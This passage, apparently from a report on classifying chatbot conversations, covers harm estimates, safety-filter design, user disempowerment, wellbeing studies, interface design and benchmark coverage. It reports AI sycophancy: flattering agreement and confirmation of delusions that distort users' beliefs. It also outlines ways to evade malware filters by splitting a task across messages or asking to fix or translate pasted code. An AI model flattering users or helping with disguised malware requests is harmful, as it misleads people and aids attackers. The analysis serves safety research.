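### Frequency and severity

Here is the health example with invented numbers for 100,000 messages, counting only harm from wrong answers.

| | Fact questions | Judgements | Delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 70,000 | 29,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 1%, or 700 | 3%, or 870 | 5%, or 50 |
| Wrong answers that do serious harm | 0.1%, or 0.7 | 2%, or 17.4 | 10%, or 5 |

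Fact questions are by far the most common and cause the least harm, while judgements cause the most in total. Delegated tasks are the most dangerous per message. One in 200 causes serious harm, compared with about one in 1,700 judgements. If people delegated 3,500 health tasks instead of 1,000, those tasks would cause as much harm in total as the judgements.

Labelled logs supply the data for the first row and tests of the system can supply the second, but the third usually comes from doctors, complaints or guesswork. A team should therefore try a few values for the third row and see whether the ranking of the cells changes. It should also record the worst plausible outcome in each cell separately, because multiplying frequency by severity can make one death look equivalent to many minor delays.

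Small percentages need care because they can represent many messages. In June 2025, the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages that concerned relationships and personal reflection came to about 50 million a day. If one in a thousand got a damaging reply, that would be 50,000 damaging replies every day. Labelling errors badly distort rare categories, so the 1.9% could easily be wrong, but even if the true share were half that, there would still be 25,000.

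### Explaining malware and writing it

Shelby and colleagues argue that labelling the requested action can improve safety filters. This claim can be tested on their two malware requests from earlier, "How does the 'ILOVEYOU' malware work?" and "Write me code for a simple malware".

A filter that works only by topic treats questions about malware and requests to write it alike. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 messages about malware, of which 800 ask how a known program works or how to remove it, and 200 ask for new malware code. Blocking the topic would stop all 1,000, including the 800 from people who are mostly curious or worried. Blocking all requests for code would stop the 200, but also every programmer who asks for code for other purposes. To block only the 200, a filter has to use both the topic and the action requested.

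Shelby and colleagues apply their labels less consistently than this suggests. They call the ILOVEYOU question a direct fact question, which they define as a request for a single verifiable fact. But their examples of an explanation request include "how does a car engine work?", and the ILOVEYOU question has the same form. As mentioned earlier, they also switch between "creative" and "functional" as the label for writing malware.

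The second inconsistency matters little. Creative and functional generation belong to the same strategy, so a filter could use the strategy instead. Moving up a level doesn't help with the first inconsistency, since fact questions and explanation requests belong to different modes. But neither mode involves producing anything new, so a rule that reviews malware requests only when they ask for new content would still treat the two messages correctly under any of the paper's labels.

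So the claim passes this test, but a test on two hand-picked messages is very easy to pass. Shelby and colleagues didn't build a filter, and they describe building a reliable automatic classifier for TUNA as a separate technical challenge.

A rule about new content would also miss some harmful requests. Someone could paste in a malicious program and ask the chatbot to fix an error in it or translate it into another programming language. TUNA classifies the first request as error solution and the second as translation, the same category it uses for turning an article into Hindi. A safety team would have to check all the actions to see which could give a person a working program.

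Action labels can't reveal a motive either, as the paper concedes. A security teacher preparing a class and a thief may send the same sentence. Even a fact question may come from someone testing the system or passing the time. A sufficiently detailed explanation can be as useful to a thief as code, so "explanation" isn't an inherently safe category. A filter can use an action label to identify what the system would provide. Whether the system should provide it depends on how much damage it could do if misused and how many people need it for good reasons.

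### Requests spread over several messages

In one conversation quoted by Shelby and colleagues, a user asks for simple malware "to understand", and the chatbot refuses. The user then asks for two more malicious programs, each with a more specific purpose, and the chatbot refuses both. All three messages have the same label, functional content generation, so a reader has to compare them in order to see that the requests are becoming more specific. This change makes the user's stated wish to understand less believable.

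That conversation is fairly easy to catch because every request in it is openly harmful. A harmful task is harder to catch when someone splits it into parts that look innocent on their own, because each message, labelled separately, would fall in a harmless cell of the table. A team can also label whole conversations or accounts, but this means examining more of what people write, and a determined user can open another account.

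Persistence after a refusal is also weak evidence of harmful intent by itself. People often rephrase legitimate requests that a chatbot has misunderstood, so counting every repeated attempt as an attack will mostly misclassify frustrated customers.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Users can also be harmed without anyone intending it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measures how often conversations with Claude could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. It calls this *disempowerment* and rates three kinds of it from none to severe.

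| Kind | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI lets a mistaken statistic pass | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgements | The user occasionally asks for an opinion on values | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance |
| Distorted actions | "should I send this now?" | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

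A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the ratings mostly measure disempowerment *potential*, the risk that disempowerment occurs. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, such as by asking for malware. A stronger model rated the rest.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Among the severe categories, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. That figure illustrates the scale of the problem but isn't an estimate for any real product, because other chatbots have different users and models.

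The breakdown by topic is more useful for a harm table:

| Topic | Conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | under 1% |

Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so an average over everything hides how high the rate is in personal ones.

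A team would learn even more by crossing topics with actions. Distorted beliefs were most often about what a third person thinks or feels. The most common way of distorting them was flattering agreement, followed by giving precise answers to questions that nobody can answer. TUNA files one question about a third person's thoughts, "what did Jane mean in this text she sent me?", under qualitative data analysis, the category for interview transcripts. It files an unanswerable question, "percent chance we will get married?", under inference and prediction, beside a question about global temperatures. A team that looked only at the action labels would see two ordinary analytical tasks, but adding the topics would show that both are among the riskier combinations of topic and action.

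Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment worse: treating the AI as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. These conditions serve much the same purpose as the groups of users in step 2. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and the risk of disempowerment mostly rose with each condition. But the same model rated both the conditions and the disempowerment from the same text, so a conversation that sounds alarming in one way may get higher ratings in the others too.

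Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but this is weaker validation than it seems because there are only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The check therefore can't establish on its own that the model can tell severe from moderate, which the 0.076% figure depends on. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in a thousand as severe, those errors alone would exceed 0.076%. On the other hand, the screening step lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the figures slightly too low.

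Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Users acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by regretting a message Claude had written for them ("it wasn't me"). These are probably underestimates, since most people who regret sending a message won't go back and tell the chatbot.

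In feedback that users submitted, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A team that used satisfaction to decide which cells are safe would miss some of the worst ones. In the same data, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why, and a change in who gives feedback could explain it.

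### The same harm, counted by person

A rate of 0.076% per conversation can still affect many people. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who has 591 conversations in a year would have a 1 − (1 − 0.00076)^591, or about 36%, chance of at least one. The cases are surely concentrated among fewer people, so the true share of people affected is lower, but it could easily be hundreds of times the rate per conversation.

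The 591 is the average number of conversations per participant in *AI-Wrapped*, by Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026), who did count people. They built a website where users upload a year of chats and get back a report in the style of Spotify's yearly summaries. In exchange, the researchers keep the results of the analysis but not the chats. The 82 participants, all adults in the United States, had 48,495 conversations in 2025.

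The most quoted result is likely to be that 73.2% of participants showed over-reliance on AI for managing their emotional and professional lives. This figure doesn't measure how common over-reliance is, because the program had to give every participant exactly three "red flags", however sensible their habits were. It was also instructed to be "witty, slightly ruthless" and to write like a comedian with a therapy licence, which encourages exaggeration.

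More than half of Fang and colleagues' participants (54.9%) were in both the largest group of red flags and the largest group of "green flags", for good habits. The researchers suggest that both may reflect how intensely people use AI. They also describe users with perfectionist flags as repeatedly refining their results. These users sent more messages per conversation on average than the others (7.1 against 6.4), but their median was lower (5.0 against 5.8), so a few very long conversations may explain the higher average. The comparison group also had only 11 people.

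AI-Wrapped is still a good way to find candidates for a harm table. For example, the program flagged a fifth of participants for trying to "debug" their emotions with AI, which a list of harms drawn up in advance might well omit. To find out how common this use is, researchers would have to let the program answer "no red flags" and check its answers against people's.

### Companionship and suggestions over three years

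A taxonomy table shows use at a single point in time, but some harms may come from the way a habit develops. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) covers 300 people's use of ChatGPT from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants used their right under European data protection law to get copies of their ChatGPT histories, then donated them for a small payment. GPT-4o labelled the resulting 138,000 conversations, which contained 825,000 turns, by topic, by the relationship between user and chatbot, and by who was steering the conversation.

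The conversations became more social. ChatGPT presented itself in human terms in 47.1% of its messages, and the rate doubled over the period. Users treated it as human in 22.5% of their messages. More users came to use it as a companion, and those conversations grew longer. Users also disclosed more kinds of personal information.

ChatGPT suggested a next step in about 43% of turns. Users followed the suggestion in 18.3% of all turns and ignored it in 24.6%. The share of conversations in which a user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%, mostly after the release of GPT-4o.

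Users may have become more obedient, but the same rise could also occur if the chatbot makes more suggestions or if conversations have become longer, giving users more chances to accept one. If people follow a suggestion in 18.3% of turns, independently each time, a two-turn conversation has a 33% chance of containing at least one such turn, and a six-turn conversation has a 70% chance. The share of suggestions that users accept, tracked month by month, would be a better measure of deference.

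Following a suggestion isn't harmful in itself. The steering label applies both when a user accepts ChatGPT's offer to put a recipe in a table, which is harmless, and when a user accepts its suggestion to confront a sister at a wedding, which could be harmful. The label becomes useful for harm analysis once a team crosses it with topic, particularly as health was the participants' most common topic, at 10.1%.

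All the participants had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the study describes committed users and leaves out people who tried ChatGPT and gave up. The models, the users and the fashion for talking to chatbots all changed over the same three years, so the data can't show that any of these changes caused the others.

### Does the kind of use affect wellbeing?

We can't tell from the logs discussed so far whether people are better or worse off after using AI. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) asked Claude users directly and compared their answers with their actual use. It surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September.

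How much people used Claude was hardly related to their wellbeing. How deliberately they used AI was. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, gives the correlations between deliberate use and four measures:

| Measure | Correlation with deliberate use |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 |
| Relationships | 0.29 |
| Feeling capable | 0.21 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 |

These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the differences between people, and one of 0.17 for about 3%. Both measures in each correlation also come from the same questionnaire, so people who feel in control of their lives may simply say they are in control of their AI use.

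*La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports small correlations between how capable people felt and how they used Claude. People who felt more capable tended to use Claude more for work, and to have it complete tasks instead of working on them together. This is the opposite of what someone who expects delegation to erode people's skills would have predicted, but confident people may find it easier to delegate, and Anthropic says the data can't establish causation.

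The most worrying result concerns people aged 18 to 24, whose sense of being capable fell by 0.27 points on a five-point scale over the six months, three times the overall fall. A quarter of them said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Anthropic reports that increased use of Claude didn't explain the fall, and that many young people start a course or a job in September, which could lower their confidence.

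Only 28% of the original group answered the second survey, and those who dropped out may have fared differently. Anthropic also wrote its own questions, though Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera that using validated ones would have been fairly easy. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but it did publish the result about young adults.

An experiment can give stronger evidence of cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, and was still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI assistants. People in the 14-day group also met more people in person. The effects on loneliness were modest, and chance alone would produce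 a difference as large as the first difference in loneliness about 3% of the time. Participants necessarily knew which group they were in, so some may have made a special effort to see friends.

This result is awkward for a harm table because 84.4% of participants used AI most often for productivity, and a safety team would have marked most of those cells as harmless. The loss seems to come from what people stop doing when they use AI, since some participants said that without it they asked other people for help. Asking a chatbot to explain a spreadsheet harms nobody, but going a year without asking a colleague for help might. The experiment took away every use at once, so it can't show which uses matter. Researchers would need a taxonomy to run a follow-up in which one group gives up only advice and another only writing.

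### Starting from reported misuse

The other way to build a harm taxonomy is to collect cases where something has already gone wrong. Marchal and colleagues' *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), an early example written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sorts about 200 incidents from media reports, dated between January 2023 and March 2024, by tactic. Some tactics use the AI's capabilities, such as impersonating a real person, while others attack the AI itself, for example by getting round its safety rules.

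A list of incidents like this includes cases that a taxonomy of ordinary use could easily miss, such as the handful of fraudsters whom a company's account exclusions and privacy thresholds would remove from its data. It also includes the victims, who are usually outside the conversation. For example, a person who gets a call in their grandson's cloned voice doesn't appear in any log.

Journalists report what is new, shocking or public. Newspapers cover a faked video of a politician, but probably not a man who stays at home with chest pain because a chatbot reassured him, or a person harmed by a chatbot's refusal to help. Incident counts also leave out harmless uses. If 20 of 200 incidents involve faked voices, nobody can work out how risky voice cloning is without knowing how many people cloned a voice for a harmless reason.

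A team can use each kind of taxonomy to check the other. It can try to place each reported incident in its own table of actions and topics. An incident that fits nowhere points to a missing category, and one that falls in a cell marked harmless is a reason to review that cell. Checking in the other direction is harder, because a cell without incidents may be safe, or its harms may go unnoticed or unreported.

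## Using a taxonomy in design

Labelled conversations can also show a design team where a product makes people work harder than necessary. The labels are good evidence of what people ask for and where they have to ask again, but much weaker evidence of what people need. The product also influences what people ask for, so a team that designs only from its own logs can go wrong without noticing.

### Requests that deserve a button

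Shelby and colleagues' TUNA taxonomy includes request types for asking for another attempt and for giving feedback on an answer. Many chatbots now have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as well as the "regenerate" button mentioned earlier, so people can do either without typing.

These requests suit buttons because they are common and mean much the same thing every time. Requests to write a letter are common too, but a "write a letter" button would save little work, because the user would still have to explain who the letter is for and what it should say. Before adding a control, a team should check how much the requests in a category vary as well as how many there are.

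A button can also lose information. The tenant who complained that her letter sounded too cold told the chatbot what to change. If she had pressed "regenerate" instead, the next draft might have been just as cold.

Adding a button also affects later counts of requests. Once people press "regenerate" instead of typing, a classifier that reads only messages will detect fewer requests for new responses, even if people want them more often than before. The team can avoid this by counting each press as the same type of request as a typed one.

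To find out whether a control helps, a company can run an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. Shelby and colleagues suggest that companies could use a taxonomy like theirs to split the results by kind of request. This makes sense because a change that helps people edit text might annoy people who want a quick fact.

### Where people have to ask again

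*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* looked for signs of trouble in about 43,100 finance and 41,500 health conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini from July to October 2025. It counted two kinds of repair: repeating an earlier request and telling the chatbot that its answer was confusing ("I don't get your answer"). A program detected repeated requests by comparing the words of each message with those of all earlier ones, and a trained classifier detected statements of confusion.

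The table gives odds ratios, which compare conversations that include an intent with those that don't, after adjusting for topic, chatbot and several features of the text. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of conversations without an intent contained a repeat, an odds ratio of 2.13 would mean that about 35% of otherwise similar conversations with the intent contained one.

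| Intent | Finance: repeats | Finance: confusion | Health: repeats | Health: confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Learning | 1.80 | 2.57 | no clear link | 1.31 |
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | no clear link |
| Analysing one's own data | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 2.01 |
| Comparing options | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.44 | no clear link |

The result for learning about finance is the most useful to a designer. Someone who asks a chatbot what a bond is still has to understand the answer, even though the request looks easy because it leaves the chatbot little to judge.

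The figures for repeats are less reliable than those for confusion. The program counts a message as a repeat if it contains nearly all the meaningful words of an earlier, shorter one. "Mortgage rates for first-time buyers in Texas" would count as a repeat of "mortgage rates", although the person may only be narrowing the question. People researching a subject often do this, so the 2.13 for complex research probably overstates their difficulties. The analysis also doesn't adjust for the number of messages, and people have more chances to repeat themselves in longer conversations.

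The study found that shorter and simpler answers are not always easier to follow, though designers often assume they are. Answers with a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeats when they were short, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer and disappeared at around 600 words. In finance, longer answers went with less confusion when their information density was low and more when it was high. The study calls this a "conversational complexity budget": people may cope with an answer that is long or dense but struggle with one that is both.

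One study suggests that a chatbot could explain unfamiliar ideas step by step, or respond to a repeated request by asking which part was unclear. Both are worth trying, but the study only observed conversations, so it can't show that either would help.

### Different answers for different kinds of request

Two older studies examined whether chatbots should treat intents differently. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, surveyed 411 people about seven intents, such as finding information, editing text and asking for advice. Over 80% of those who used chatbots for help with text were satisfied. Dissatisfaction was highest for creative ideas, at about 9% of Chinese-language respondents and 18% of English-language respondents.

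People also wanted different features for different intents. About 55% thought personalization would help with advice, leisure or creative ideas, but only 22% thought it would help with specialist problems. For those, people preferred tools for maths and programming. Fewer than 40% wanted detailed answers for leisure.

The satisfaction scores describe chatbots that are long out of date, and the survey spread mainly through the social media accounts of graduate students and professors. One of the seven intents, using a model through a programming interface, is a way of reaching the model rather than a purpose. But the general finding, that people want different things from an answer depending on why they asked, probably still holds.

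Recognizing the intent doesn't guarantee a better answer, however. *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the choices of 211 people who wrote messages to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The model assigned each message one of 24 intents, which the participant could correct. It then answered both the original message and a version rewritten with a template for that intent. Participants chose between the two answers without knowing which was which.

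Even when the model had recognized the intent, participants more often preferred the answer to their own wording, by 56.6% to 43.4% with GPT-3.5 and 53.5% to 46.5% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 difference could be due to chance.

The templates may be the cause. One intent covers requests to translate or summarize, but its template is a request for step-by-step instructions on how to use something. A person who wanted a letter translated could have received instructions on how to get it translated. A team therefore has to test the response it designed for each category, as well as whether the classifier picks the right category. With GPT-4, participants did prefer the rewritten version for five of the 24 intents, including troubleshooting and idea generation, but with that many intents, a few such results would probably occur by chance.

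### What people ask for and what they need

A log records demand, meaning the requests people thought of making and believed the product could handle. A need may never appear in the log because the person doesn't know the product could help or is too embarrassed to ask. Demand can also come from a fault in the product. If thousands of people ask for shorter answers, they probably need shorter answers by default rather than a "shorten" button.

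Anthropic built an AI interviewer because its usage data showed what people did with Claude but much less about how they felt or what they hoped for. The company tested it on 1,250 professionals, then invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview during one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer, a version of Claude, asked a fixed list of questions and added follow-up questions based on the answers.

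Other Claude-based classifiers then sorted the interviews. Each person got one category for what they most wanted from AI, but could have several concerns.

| Hope | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help managing daily life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
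| More free time | 11.1% | Weaker thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Lack of laws and oversight | 14.7% |
| Solving society's problems | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Building a business | 8.7% | Surveillance | 13.1% |
| Learning | 8.4% | Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Creative work | 5.6% | Loss of meaning or creativity | 11.7% |

The two columns of percentages aren't comparable, because people voiced 2.3 concerns on average.

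Many people began their interviews by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some who wanted to automate their emails turned out to want more time with their families. A log would contain only the emails. The underlying goal matters to a designer because someone who wants to get home earlier might prefer a tool that handles routine messages by itself to one that helps them write better ones.

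But a deeper answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Almost any practical wish leads to family, health or money if the interviewer keeps asking why, so the 11.1% figure for free time depends partly on how far Claude pressed people.

The questions also influenced the answers. Claude asked what AI would do for people if they could "wave a magic wand", which invites people to name large ambitions such as curing diseases. It then asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to that vision, so people were likely to mention fears connected with their hopes. The shares can also change a lot depending on how the classifier counts. Emotional support was the main thing AI had already provided for 6.1% of people, but 16% mentioned it as a benefit somewhere in the interview.

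Using an AI as the interviewer may also have affected the results. Some people may tell a machine things they would hide from a stranger, while others may be more polite about AI when talking to one. Because Claude both asked the questions and sorted the answers, it could have misinterpreted the same remark at both stages.

The people in the sample were all Claude users who had chosen to spend time talking about AI, and 67% viewed AI positively. When Anthropic surveyed Americans, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. The questions are too different for the gap between these percentages to measure the sample's bias, but 81,000 volunteers can't represent people who avoid AI.

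The interviews also give designers a reason not to divide users into enthusiasts and worriers. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A designer might therefore need to offer the same person both sympathetic conversation and a way to limit it.

### A list of questions made for designers

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) presents an early taxonomy of user needs that designers can use. It covers explainable AI, meaning methods that help people understand an AI system and its results. Because an explanation answers a question, each need is written as a question a user might ask.

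The researchers began with the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce and worked out which questions each could answer. They then added questions about a system's data, output and performance, which gave them nine categories of question. Next, they interviewed 20 designers and other user-experience specialists at IBM about what users of their products wanted to know, and showed the interviewees the categories on cards.

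The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 because they didn't apply to AI products generally, and used the remaining 24 to add five new forms of question. They also found gaps within the categories. For example, users wanted to know how large the training data was and whom it left out.

One of the interviewees worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. Its users needed to know the reason for a delay because it determined what they did next. Nobody can do much about a storm, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem. A team designing such a tool could use the question bank like this:

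| Question from a user | What the tool could show |
|---|---|
| What data did the system learn from? | The source, size and gaps of the data |
| Why does it expect this delivery to be late? | The factors that contributed most |
| What if we changed the carrier? | How the prediction changes |
| What would make the delivery arrive on time? | The smallest change that would alter the prediction |

The team would ask its users which of these questions matter most, build explanations for those, and check whether people could then answer their own questions. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a full process, in which users' questions guide the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation. They demonstrated it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

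The question bank's main weakness is that it started from what algorithms could explain, so it was bound to favour questions that already had answers. The interviews corrected some of this, but they were with designers, who were speaking for their users. One designer, who worked on a tool for choosing treatments, said doctors disliked having the system explain its reasoning because they already knew how to choose a treatment. They wanted help with everything around that decision, which a better explanation of the algorithm wouldn't provide.

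### How a persona changes what people ask for

Design can change the requests a team is trying to measure. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, ran an experiment on Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot platform. In December 2025, the platform randomly assigned 9,586 new users to either a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. Both personas used the same underlying model and differed only in their instructions.

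People with the warm persona had 24.2% more exchanges with the chatbot and created 12.3% more files, such as images and reports. Their intents also varied more. The researchers sorted the exchanges into carrying out a task, socializing and exploring knowledge, then measured the variety with a formula from information theory:

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln 3

Here p is the share of a person's exchanges in each category. The result is 0 if all the exchanges are of one kind, about 0.63 if they are split equally between two kinds, and 1 if split equally among all three. The warm persona raised average entropy by 5.8%, which is a small change because the average was only about 0.27.

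In the first session, the persona's effect depended on how people opened the conversation. It made no clear difference to those who opened with a task. With the persona, those who opened by socializing had 16.0% more exchanges and more varied intents, but didn't create more files. Those who opened with a question about knowledge had 15.9% more exchanges and created 18.7% more files, but their intents were no more varied. Longer conversations leave more room for a second kind of request, but the results for this last group suggest that length alone doesn't explain the extra variety among those who opened by socializing.

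Over the following days, the warm persona increased sessions that opened with socializing by 49.4% and sessions that opened with a task by 12.2%. If the neutral persona led to 100 sessions of each kind, the warm one would lead to about 149 and 112, and socializing would rise from 50% to 57% of the two combined. A company with logs only from the warm version might conclude that its users wanted companionship and make the chatbot even warmer.

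This is strong evidence that a persona can change what people ask for, because the personas were assigned at random. But it comes from one platform over less than three weeks, and more use doesn't necessarily benefit anyone. The researchers counted files but didn't measure whether people found them useful.

### People who gave up

A similar loop can form around any frequent category. The team adds a button for those requests, the button makes them easier to send, and the next log contains even more of them. Meanwhile, people whom the product serves badly stop asking, so their requests appear less often in the log.

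Suppose 1,000 people want help with writing and another 1,000 want help with a benefits form. Each week the chatbot satisfies 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, and only satisfied people come back.

| Week | Writing requests | Form requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 200 |
| 3 | 810 | 40 |
| 4 | 729 | 8 |

By the fourth week, about 1% of requests are for help with forms, although as many people needed that help as needed help with writing. Counting repairs would miss anyone who left without complaining.

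The easiest way for designers to address this is to look separately at what new users ask for in their first week, before the disappointed ones have left, and at which categories people abandon. They can also contact former users and people who never signed up. Even among the active users in Anthropic's interviews, 18.9% described AI as not having delivered what they hoped for, so people who left probably have more disappointments to report.

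When a team adds a button or changes a persona, it can keep a small random group of users on the old version. If form requests stay steady in that group but fall among everyone else, the new design is probably steering people away from making them. The team can then compare how often people in each group get the result they wanted, to see whether the change helped users or only increased use.

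## Using a taxonomy to test systems

Companies and researchers compare AI systems by giving them the same prepared cases and scoring the answers. A set of such cases, called a benchmark, can be very large and still leave out much of what people do with a chatbot. A taxonomy helps to show what is missing, because a team can put the same labels on test cases and on real messages. The procedure has five steps:

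1. Label the cases in existing tests with the taxonomy's categories.
2. Compare their mix with the mix in real conversations, and note which categories have few cases or none.
3. Fill the gaps with real requests or newly written ones.
4. Score each system separately in every category.
5. Decide whether to combine the scores into a total, and how much weight to give each category.

### Climate questions in a benchmark and in real life

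Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, carried out the first two steps for a single subject. They collected 6,070 climate questions that people asked AI systems. About half came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the rest came from ClimateQ&A, a specialized chatbot that members of the French public used. They compared these with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a graduate-level climate science benchmark that language models generated from textbooks.

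A language model labelled every question by topic, intent and the form of answer the person would expect, such as a list or a short paragraph. It could give up to three labels of each kind, in order of importance, and the first label counted most. When it gave three, their weights were 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

| | Much more common in ClimaQA | More common among users |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | atmospheric science, by about 63 percentage points | climate policy, the move to clean energy |
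| Intent | looking up a fact, by about 40 points | general advice, practical writing |
| Form of answer | a single value, a brief statement, multiple choice | paragraphs, lists |

Fact lookup accounted for as much as 60% of the benchmark, and the gaps in the form of answer reached 37 points. The difference in topics could have caused the differences in intent and form, so Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions about atmospheric science and found the same pattern.

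The result shows that a high score on ClimaQA is little evidence that a system can advise a homeowner on heat pumps or help a student write a speech. The result is weaker evidence about climate benchmarks in general, because ClimaQA was the only one in the comparison. Some of the mismatch is deliberate. Hardly anyone sends a chatbot a multiple-choice question, but a program can mark the answers without judgement. Requests for advice seldom have a correct answer to compare against, which is a large part of why benchmarks contain so few of them.

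Liu and colleagues suggest drawing test material from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose mix of topics was 82% to 88% similar to that of people's questions. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 100% when two mixes are identical, but it can stay high when they differ a lot. If one source is 60% policy and 40% science and another is 40% policy and 60% science, their similarity is still 92%. The reports also supply only topics, so someone would still have to turn a paragraph about sea levels into the kind of request people make, such as a request for advice on whether to buy a house near the coast.

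### Messages that ask for several things

Some TUNA request types, such as question answering, summarization and translation, have well-known benchmarks. Shelby and colleagues leave open whether all 57 types have benchmarks, and whether broad benchmarks concentrate on a few of them. They also warn that tests built from machine-written messages may lack details real people include, such as background information and small talk.

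Having a test for each type wouldn't be enough, because people combine them. The pirate request mentioned at the start shows how much one short message can contain:

| Part of the message | Request type | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Act as a 17th-century pirate" | persona directive | The answer sounds like an encyclopedia |
| "using bullet points" | stylistic constraint | The pirate tells a long story instead |
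| "please" | social etiquette | Very little, but the word shouldn't change the answer |
| "compare a galleon and a frigate" | comparative analysis | The answer describes both ships without comparing them |

Suppose a system gets the persona right in 90% of tests, the format right in 90% and the comparison right in 90%. When a message asks for all three, the system might get them all right 90% of the time if it always fails on the same messages, 70% if it never fails at two things at once, or about 73% if the failures are independent. A team can't tell from three separate benchmarks which figure applies.

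The parts of a request can also conflict. A 17th-century pirate wouldn't know about 18th-century frigates, so it's unclear whether the response should include them. Testing personas and comparisons separately wouldn't reveal this problem.

A team can't test every combination of request types. TUNA's 57 types form 1,596 pairs, before counting groups of three or four. Its 14 strategies form only 91 pairs, so a team could label a few thousand real messages by strategy, find the most common pairs, and write or sample test cases for those.

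### An early attempt with users' own cases

One way to fill gaps is to ask people for examples. In *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) collected several recent conversations with AI systems from each of 712 participants across 23 countries. After cleaning, they had 1,846 cases in English and Chinese from 15 services. Participants chose an intent for each case from a list of six, so the researchers didn't have to guess it.

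| Intent | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 573 | 31% |
| Professional problems | 528 | 29% |
| Advice | 269 | 15% |
| Creative ideas | 193 | 10% |
| Leisure | 159 | 9% |
| Help with text | 124 | 7% |

GPT-4 then scored the answers of 10 services, using five criteria suited to the intent of each case and a reference answer that counted as 8 out of 10. This is a sensible use of a taxonomy, because a good answer to a factual question may be short and plain, while someone who wants ideas for an advertisement will expect several. The scores correlated closely with participants' reported satisfaction (0.95) and with people's choices between pairs of answers (0.94). Such correlations can be high even if GPT-4 often misjudges individual answers, because those errors partly cancel out when scores are averaged.

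The mix of cases is harder to defend as a picture of how people use AI systems. Help with text makes up only 7% of cases, although writing accounted for more than a third of ChatGPT messages in July 2024, a few months after the survey. People choosing a few conversations to share with a researcher may well prefer a neat question to a pasted letter full of names. Professional problems also make up 42% of the Chinese cases but 18% of the English ones, so a simple average over all cases depends on how many people answered in each language.

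The participants chose their own labels, but they weren't consistent either. One of the examples of seeking creativity is a request to explain photosynthesis to a nine-year-old, which would count as an explanation request under TUNA.

### WildSEEK

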